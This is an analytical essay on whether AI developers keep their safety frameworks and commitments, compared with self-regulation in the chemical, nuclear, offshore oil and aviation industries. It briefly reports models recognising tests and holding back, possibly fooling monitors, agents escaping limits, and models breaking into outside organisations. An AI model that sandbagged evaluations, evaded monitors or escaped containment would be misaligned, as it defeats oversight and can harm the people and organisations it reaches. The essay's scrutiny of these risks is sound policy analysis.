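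The index supports much of what Stelling and colleagues found, including the shortage of numerical thresholds and independent audits. But the two assessments are not fully separate, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess the frameworks. The institute's panel was much more generous, giving Anthropic a B-, while SaferAI's researchers had given an older version of Anthropic's policy 34%. Neither score is therefore an absolute measure of safety, but both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the other companies.

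The index also reflects its makers' views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing. Stuart Russell, who wants the developers' approach overhauled, is on the panel.

It also found that no company had run an uplift study on the flagship model under review. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay some of their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. One reviewer thought the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for.

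### The missing probabilities

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, though they speak only for themselves. They argue that a company managing a catastrophic risk should estimate the chances that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous capability, that its tests will miss one, and that its safeguards will be inadequate, and then estimate how much risk remains. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, in versions up to March 2025, and found that none included a process for making these estimates.

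They argue that a test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because somebody may later find a better prompt, give the model better tools or train it a little further. The result is even less reliable if the model can recognise a test and hold back. Yet companies often describe the capabilities they have found as if they were all the capabilities the model has.

NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the levels of risk at which it would stop. Collman and colleagues want AI companies to do the same, even if the first numbers are guesses. They think superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their argument doesn't depend on that view. Some of the frameworks they reviewed are now out of date, but Stelling and colleagues reviewed later versions from OpenAI and others and still found no risk tolerance that combined probability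 with severity.

A small calculation shows why these numbers matter. Suppose that p is the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, m is the chance that tests miss the capability if it is there, and f is the chance that the safeguards fail once the company has found it. The chance that the capability is present without effective protection is then:

residual exposure = p × (m + (1 − m) × f)

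If p = 0.3, m = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the part in brackets is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.084, or 8.4%. The three input values are invented and don't describe any real model.

| Change to the example | Residual exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.084 |
| Halve p, to 0.15 | 0.042 |
| Halve m, to 0.1 | 0.057 |
| Halve f, to 0.05 | 0.072 |
| Perfect tests (m = 0) | 0.030 |
| Perfect safeguards (f = 0) | 0.060 |

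The result is most sensitive to p, since halving p halves the exposure. But once a company has trained a model, better testing won't change whether the model has the capability. Of the two factors the company can still improve, m matters more in this example. Missed capabilities account for 0.06 of the 0.084, and even perfect safeguards wouldn't reduce that part, because the company wouldn't know it needed them.

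This is also why it can be sensible to act on an ambiguous result, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A company that does this will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but it will miss fewer dangerous ones.

The formula is crude. It assumes that a missed capability has no protection, which is too pessimistic, since every commercial model has some ordinary safeguards. It also assumes that testing and safeguards fail independently, which may be too optimistic, since a model that can fool a test may also be able to fool a monitor. An exposure of 8.4% isn't an 8.4% chance of catastrophe, because somebody still has to misuse the capability, or the model has to use it harmfully by itself.

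Published test results can't supply the missing values either. Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but f could differ from 8.5% because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, so the true figure could be much higher or lower than either number. None of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had set a proper numerical target for such safeguards, so outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether 91.5% is enough.

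### Models that never leave the building

So far the example assumes that safeguards are running. Inside the companies, they often aren't.

Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote in Fortune after the Hugging Face attack that policy had an enormous blind spot. The White House had begun, in practice, to require tests before the release of advanced models, but these tests don't cover companies' use of their newest models in their own work, which was already extensive. By contrast, governments oversee what goes on inside laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and plants that handle toxic chemicals, as well as the products that come out.

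Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, made a similar complaint in September (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said that models inside the companies hadn't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that companies hadn't always deployed internal safeguards. He also doubted that published evaluations represented how companies had used their models. He didn't tie this to a specific incident, but Anthropic has acknowledged that when its models broke into three organisations, they lacked the monitoring and classifiers of the public versions.

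If a company switches off the safeguards, f in the formula is 1 unless containment holds. When f is 1, the exposure equals p, so in the example it rises from 0.084 to 0.3. Better testing doesn't change that result if the company finds the capability but leaves the model unprotected.

A company can test thoroughly but too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use. It was the only company to disclose the order of the two, so its competitors may not have done better.

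Part of the problem is how companies have classified the danger. Collman and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 treated automated AI research mainly as a form of misuse, in which somebody else gets hold of a powerful model. Keeping the model secure would help with that, but not if the developer's own use of the model produced a system that nobody could control.

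Companies can close this gap without giving up their frameworks. Google DeepMind has since added internal deployment to its framework, and OpenAI applied some of its Astra safeguards during development. California's law also requires large developers to cover internal deployment in their published frameworks. Toner's simplest proposal is to run the usual release tests on the best model inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. That would catch a capability that had been in use for months without a release. It could still miss an accident during testing, which is how the Hugging Face attack began.

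### Would numbers be false precision?

The companies' best reply to this is that the science is too young for precise numbers. A nuclear engineer can draw on decades of data about pumps and valves, whereas an AI developer may have had a model for only a few weeks. An invented probability could make a guess look like a measurement, and managers could start to treat it as a pass mark. Google DeepMind was similarly cautious about misalignment, calling its thresholds exploratory and declining to attach explicit criteria for acceptable risk to them. Cohere left out autonomous replication altogether, partly because it considered the research methods immature.

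This objection has some merit. Stelling and colleagues found the lowest ceiling, 39%, in setting and measuring acceptable risk, and they suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. The example shows the difficulty too. If p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, m from 0.1 to 0.4 and f from 0.05 to 0.3, the exposure could be from about 1.5% to 29%, which is too wide a range to justify reporting 8.4%.

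But a company could report the range. A regulator, or the company's own board, would learn from a twentyfold spread that the evidence can't support a confident decision. When OpenAI cleared Astra for release, it had already judged that the remaining risk was low enough, and leaving out the number only makes that judgment harder to challenge.

Companies also use numbers when they find them useful. OpenAI has defined a threshold for AI self-improvement partly as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Naver promised to repeat its evaluations every three months, or sooner if a model's performance increased sixfold. People can argue about these figures and improve them, even if they are badly chosen.

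The reply is weakest on governance, because a company doesn't need mature science to appoint a risk officer, give a board committee real authority or decide who must stop a test when an alarm goes off. An internal auditor could have checked whether OpenAI had such a rule without knowing the value of p, m or f.

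## Do companies keep their safety promises when keeping them is costly?

A company may drop a good safety rule if it becomes expensive to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's expanded monitoring used about 20% extra computing power. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power to train better models or serve more customers.

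### Why a company might skip a safeguard it believes in

As an invented example, suppose that two companies, A and B, each earn 10, and that a safeguard costs 2. If only one of them skips the safeguard, it releases its products sooner and takes 3 worth of business from the other. But skipping also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would hurt the whole industry, so each company that skips costs A and B an average of 3 each.

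| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| **A skips it** | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A earns 10 by skipping it and 8 by keeping it. If B skips it, A earns 4 by skipping and 2 by keeping. A therefore gains 2 by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had kept the safeguard. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

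This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Each company's managers may fully understand the danger, but half the benefit of their safeguard goes to their rival. The table also leaves out everyone else, and in a real catastrophe most of the victims would have no stake in either company.

Outside enforcement can change the choice. Let G be what a company gains by skipping the safeguard, q the chance that somebody catches it, and F the penalty if they do. The company gains G and expects to lose q × F, so skipping doesn't pay when:

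q × F ≥ G

In the table, G is 2, so the penalty has to be at least 4 if an inspector catches half of all violations, and at least 20 if the inspector catches one in ten.

Suppose skipping a safeguard gives a company a head start worth $50 million, and the chance of getting caught is 20%. The penalty, F, would have to be at least $250 million to deter the company. A single $1 million fine, the maximum under California's law, wouldn't be enough even if the state caught every violation. But F includes everything the company stands to lose, so a small fine could still matter if it came with a scandal that drove customers away. A regulator with the power to stop a training run can also take away the head start itself.

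Companies also compete repeatedly, which gives them a way to cooperate without a regulator. Suppose A keeps its safeguard only as long as B does. If B skips its safeguard, it gains 2 once but loses 4 in every later round, because each company then earns 4 instead of 8. If B values each round at d times the round before, it does at least as well by keeping the safeguard when 2 ≤ 4d/(1 − d), so d must be at least one third. A company that expects to be around for years can meet that condition fairly easily.

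But A has to be able to see whether B has skipped, and the companies say they can't. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it had paused training, even though this weakened its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that the more careful companies don't fall behind. Cooperation also becomes harder if one company expects to take a decisive lead soon, since it has little reason to care about later rounds.

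### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped this requirement in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Under that version, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

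Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said it had hoped its policy would lead to industry standards or laws, and that this had only partly happened.

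This is a serious argument, and it matches the case in the table where the company that keeps its safeguard earns 2 and its rival earns 10. But every company can use it, including the least careful one. Anthropic also knew that it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to pause would matter most when pausing meant falling behind them.

Karnofsky, who set out the general form of the if-then commitment in 2024, argued in favour of the change. He now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company credit for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. But he thinks it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another's commitments.

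Version 3.0 also added requirements that Anthropic publish a roadmap of its safety goals and have outside reviewers examine its risk reports. In February, Anthropic promised that by 1 January 2027 it would develop a way of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's own *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded this goal as complete on 6 October. The work is useful, but the goal didn't require the company to hold back a model, so it was a much easier promise to keep than the one Anthropic had removed.

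Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

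These conditions make the clause stricter than it first appears, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The reasoning behind the clause is strongest for misuse, because if a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI protects people less by withholding the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because another model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger, however many such models other companies have released. Hugging Face would have been no better off in July if a competitor's agents had also been loose.

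### What happened to the White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the 16 companies had fulfilled them. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models with outside red-teamers, and looked for evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered the 30 questions for each company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

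The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored better on some commitments than on others. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the individual scores it describes.

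This is roughly what the incentive argument predicts, since the companies did best where their customers would notice. But it doesn't prove that they broke their promises. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published and scored anything unpublished as zero, although only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company may have excellent security and sensible reasons not to describe it.

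Some scores may also be too high. Many companies got passing scores on watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated sound and images, because they didn't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. There is also no way to tell which of the promised steps the companies would have taken anyway.

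Wang and colleagues' strongest criticism is of the agreement itself, because the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments or telling the public about progress. In the formula, q depended almost entirely on what the companies chose to reveal, and F included no legal penalty.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The same companies have also delayed their own work for the sake of safety. OpenAI paused twice in three months, first in August after the Hugging Face attack and again after the incident of 20 September. Training resumed 11 days after that incident, on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

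Anthropic announced in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November, it delayed the start of its next frontier model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

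| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some frontier training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The July attack and early evidence about Astra's abilities |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments for several weeks | A security review in the month after it disclosed three breaches |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October | An agent reached an outside chatbot |
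| Autumn | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its standards |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model until January at the earliest | A precaution, according to the company |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some advanced models, and some internal use of one | Models had not met its standards, or testing was still under way |

These delays set a company back in a fast-moving industry. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week delay.

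OpenAI's decision in August to hold back its largest run is the best example of a company keeping a costly promise. Its 2025 framework required safeguards during development as well as before release for any model that reached the Critical level. When early tests suggested that Astra might reach that level, OpenAI held back the run while it strengthened the development safeguards, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. But OpenAI also cited the attack on Hugging Face, so we can't tell whether the test results alone would have been enough.

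In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But in November, Anthropic slowed down by itself, at least for six weeks. It had already given up its pledge to pause, so a company can evidently show restraint without a binding promise, though it is also free to change its mind.

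### How much the restraint proves

Most of these decisions came after something had gone wrong in public. OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its agents had escaped their limits, and Anthropic announced its August measures a month after disclosing three breaches. Acting late is better than not acting, but the companies promised in their frameworks to act before harm occurred. Restraint is also easier after a visible accident, because customers and politicians are already watching.

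Anthropic's pre-training delay is the main exception. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one led to it. But it came after months of public pressure, including his own call in September for the whole industry to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people dismissed that call as marketing ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering. Anthropic had only recently gone public when it announced the delay, and its shares were up 8% that day, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times.

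One day's share price is very weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to something else. But if investors do reward caution, the gain from skipping safeguards is smaller than assumed in the table, and companies may need less outside pressure to keep their safeguards. A company could have selfish reasons for a delay that also makes people safer, but it may stop delaying when those reasons disappear.

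The companies also chose how much to give up. Anthropic delayed its largest project but continued its smaller research projects, and it had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra (Exame, 2026), so holding back GPT-6.1 didn't keep its customers waiting very long. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or it may have accepted a risk it had previously refused, and its customers can't tell which.

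Anthropic wants all companies to do more than it plans to do alone. It plans to experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model that advances its capabilities to help build the next one. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which is roughly four to six times as long. He may well be sincere about both figures, since a company can wait longer without falling behind if it expects its rivals to wait too.

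Amodei says he will extend Anthropic's pre-training delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic also plans to finish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), so it will be writing the policy around the time it decides whether to end the delay.

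Outsiders struggle to check even simple claims about what happens inside these companies. In August, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) explains that OpenAI said the team remained. In November, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text, hoping to give the industry a common measure of progress. According to TechCrunch, nobody else can verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

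Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and considers the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design. His ratings are one person's judgments, but his test of accountability, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens, is helpful. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. In 2026, the companies disclosed more than before and explained some of their decisions, but they chose what to disclose, and the explanations were voluntary.

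### Profit, reputation and staff

Former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued from their own experience in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist that pressure by giving control to a non-profit board whose duty was to the company's mission. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

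They lost that fight, so they are hardly neutral witnesses. A law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The episode is good evidence that a board's formal power may have little effect when staff and investors want something else, but it is therefore a poor test of any particular safety promise.

The usual reply is that companies have other reasons to behave well. Mark Zuckerberg has pointed to competition and legal liability, and Amodei adds the need to attract recruits. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that commercial incentives can lead to a "race to the bottom", but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After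 a few recruits have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This could plausibly change the payoffs. In the table, neither company would want to skip the safeguard if keeping it attracted staff and customers worth more than 2. However, Amodei runs the company that benefits from this story, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some recruits may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at considerable cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

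Reputation also puts pressure on companies only over what people can see. Customers can compare published safety reports, but they can't see whether a company has switched off a monitor during an internal test. Employees can, and they may be outsiders' best source of information. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September brought safety concerns to a much wider audience. But many employees own shares in their company, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the chief executive the board had tried to remove.

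Liability gives a company a strong reason to prevent accidents that it could be made to pay for. It is less effective when victims can't trace the harm to a particular model, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its shareholders have no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times its value than one that would bankrupt it.

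## Has self-regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

Chemical makers, nuclear operators, oil companies and aircraft manufacturers promised to control dangers that outsiders could hardly see before AI companies did. They all helped to regulate themselves, often because they knew more about their own equipment than government inspectors did. Some of these arrangements worked well, some achieved very little, and one contributed to two plane crashes.

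### Chemicals: a promise without a penalty

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for their rivals' accidents. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association set up Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

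The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but a decade later it had never done so.

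King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that the plants had to report to the US government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, judged by how small a spill legally requires an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

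The firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms, and afterwards they improved more slowly than firms that stayed out. The second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, though that test was weak because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more accurately. Still, none of the tests showed that membership helped.

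The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in the same years. Without non-members to compare against, the association could have presented that fall as proof that its programme worked.

Dirty firms had the most to gain from joining, since membership made them look like everyone else, and nobody forced them to improve afterwards. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified this kind of collective action problem in the programme. King and Lenox add that the members had joined forces to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing any pollution.

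### Nuclear power: peer review with a regulator behind it

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wanted strict government standards, but it warned that meeting them would not guarantee safety. It said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO.

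INPO sends its own staff and engineers from other power companies to inspect every American plant about every two years. In 2011 there were 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Chief executives hear the criticism in person. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed annual meeting where they also see all the plants ranked from best to worst. Poor performers can pay more for insurance, which Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists among the reasons the system works.

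Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on more than 100 interviews and judged the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. His title refers to the companies' belief that a serious accident at any plant would threaten all of them. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was also impressed, reporting in 2011 that the industry had greatly reduced emergency shutdowns and had cut collective radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

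The commission gave INPO only part of the credit. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plants earn more when they run without interruption, so nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed. INPO's inspection reports are also confidential, and much of the praise for it comes from people inside the industry.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The company didn't fix them until the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to close in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

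INPO can also ask the regulator, the NRC, for help. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its assessments to the NRC, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Power companies knew that if they ignored INPO, they might have to deal with the NRC.

Serious failures occurred even with both bodies overseeing the industry. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin layer of steel. Lochbaum (2017) argues that a breach could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. The regulator also had weaknesses. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight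 complained that the NRC had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

### Offshore oil: the company makes the case, the regulator judges it

On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Workers had restarted a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing, because the system for passing on maintenance information had broken down. Government inspectors had visited the platform, but they worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production, and their visits were too superficial to reveal how badly the company managed its risks.

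Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in his 1990 report. He recommended that a separate safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, take over, and that each operator write a safety case, a structured argument that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its platform. Under the regulations that followed, a company could not operate a platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

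Cullen reasoned that a company can follow a detailed rulebook and still miss a danger its writers never thought of. The company knows its platform best, so it has to explain why the platform is safe, but somebody else decides whether the explanation is good enough.

Britain hasn't had another platform disaster on that scale, but such accidents are rare, so this is only modest evidence that the change worked. Ordinary accidents are more informative. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as in European waters. Petroleum News notes that many of the same companies operated in both. Weather, water depth and reporting differ between the regions, but the companies' values can't easily explain such a large gap.

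The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* calls the British safety-case model essentially self-regulatory and objects that it leaves too much of the difficult work to oil companies. That would certainly be true if the regulator accepted every safety case it received. The regulator needs examiners who understand the engineering well enough to reject a bad one, but they are expensive and often have better offers from the industry.

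William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, favoured an oil-industry body like INPO, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The commission warned that the American Petroleum Institute could not be trusted to set safety standards while it also lobbied for the industry. But in 2011, the industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

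### Aviation: Boeing employees who represented the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the work on its behalf. Boeing pays its authorised employees and manages their careers, but they are supposed to act for the government when they approve part of a Boeing aircraft.

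In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A September 2020 investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which Boeing employees who represented the Federal Aviation Administration knew about potential safety problems but did not alert the agency. Boeing had also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, although federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four.

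In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who responded reported undue pressure. The FAA was also too close to Boeing. The committee described cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful late in the aircraft's development, and some FAA officials knew only about the earlier, weaker version.

The FAA relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the failure. Delegation failed here because the FAA relied on people whose careers depended on Boeing, and it had too few other ways to learn what they knew. Congress's December 2020 reform law kept the system but gave the FAA more control over which employees could represent it and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work.

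### Pollution in Gujarat: who chooses the auditor?

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

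*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and kept the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

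Near the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% were over it. Auditors especially often reported numbers slightly below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant was within the limit.

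The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so their honesty depended on who was paying them and whether anyone would check.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that compares the change with the normal spread of readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of those readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

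Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The regulator's behaviour probably explains this. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70% of cases. When a plant was less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. More honest audits made no visible difference to plants that were unlikely to be punished for what the audits found.

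Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also measured the effects for only two years, and the engineers who checked the auditors might have begun colluding with them later. Gujarat's government was convinced enough to begin assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

### What separates success from failure

| Arrangement | Who checked | Who could punish failure | Result |
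|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Each company checked itself | The trade association, which never expelled anyone | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| INPO | INPO staff and engineers from other power companies | The NRC, insurers and fellow chief executives | Better safety, with some serious lapses |
| North Sea safety cases | A government regulator | The regulator | No platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since |
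| 737 MAX certification | Partly Boeing's own employees | The FAA, which lacked important facts | Two crashes and 346 deaths |
| Gujarat's old audits | Auditors whom the plants chose and paid | The regulator, which received false reports | About 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat's new audits | Auditors assigned at random, with repeat checks | The regulator | Far fewer false reports, and less pollution from the dirtiest plants |

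These results fit the deterrence formula, since a company has little to fear if either its chance of getting caught (q) or the penalty (F) is very low. Responsible Care had almost no penalties. The FAA could impose enormous ones, and it eventually grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, but Boeing's chance of getting caught was low because it controlled so much of the information. In Gujarat, the experiment raised the chance of getting caught for every plant in the new system, and the plants that also faced high penalties reduced their pollution.

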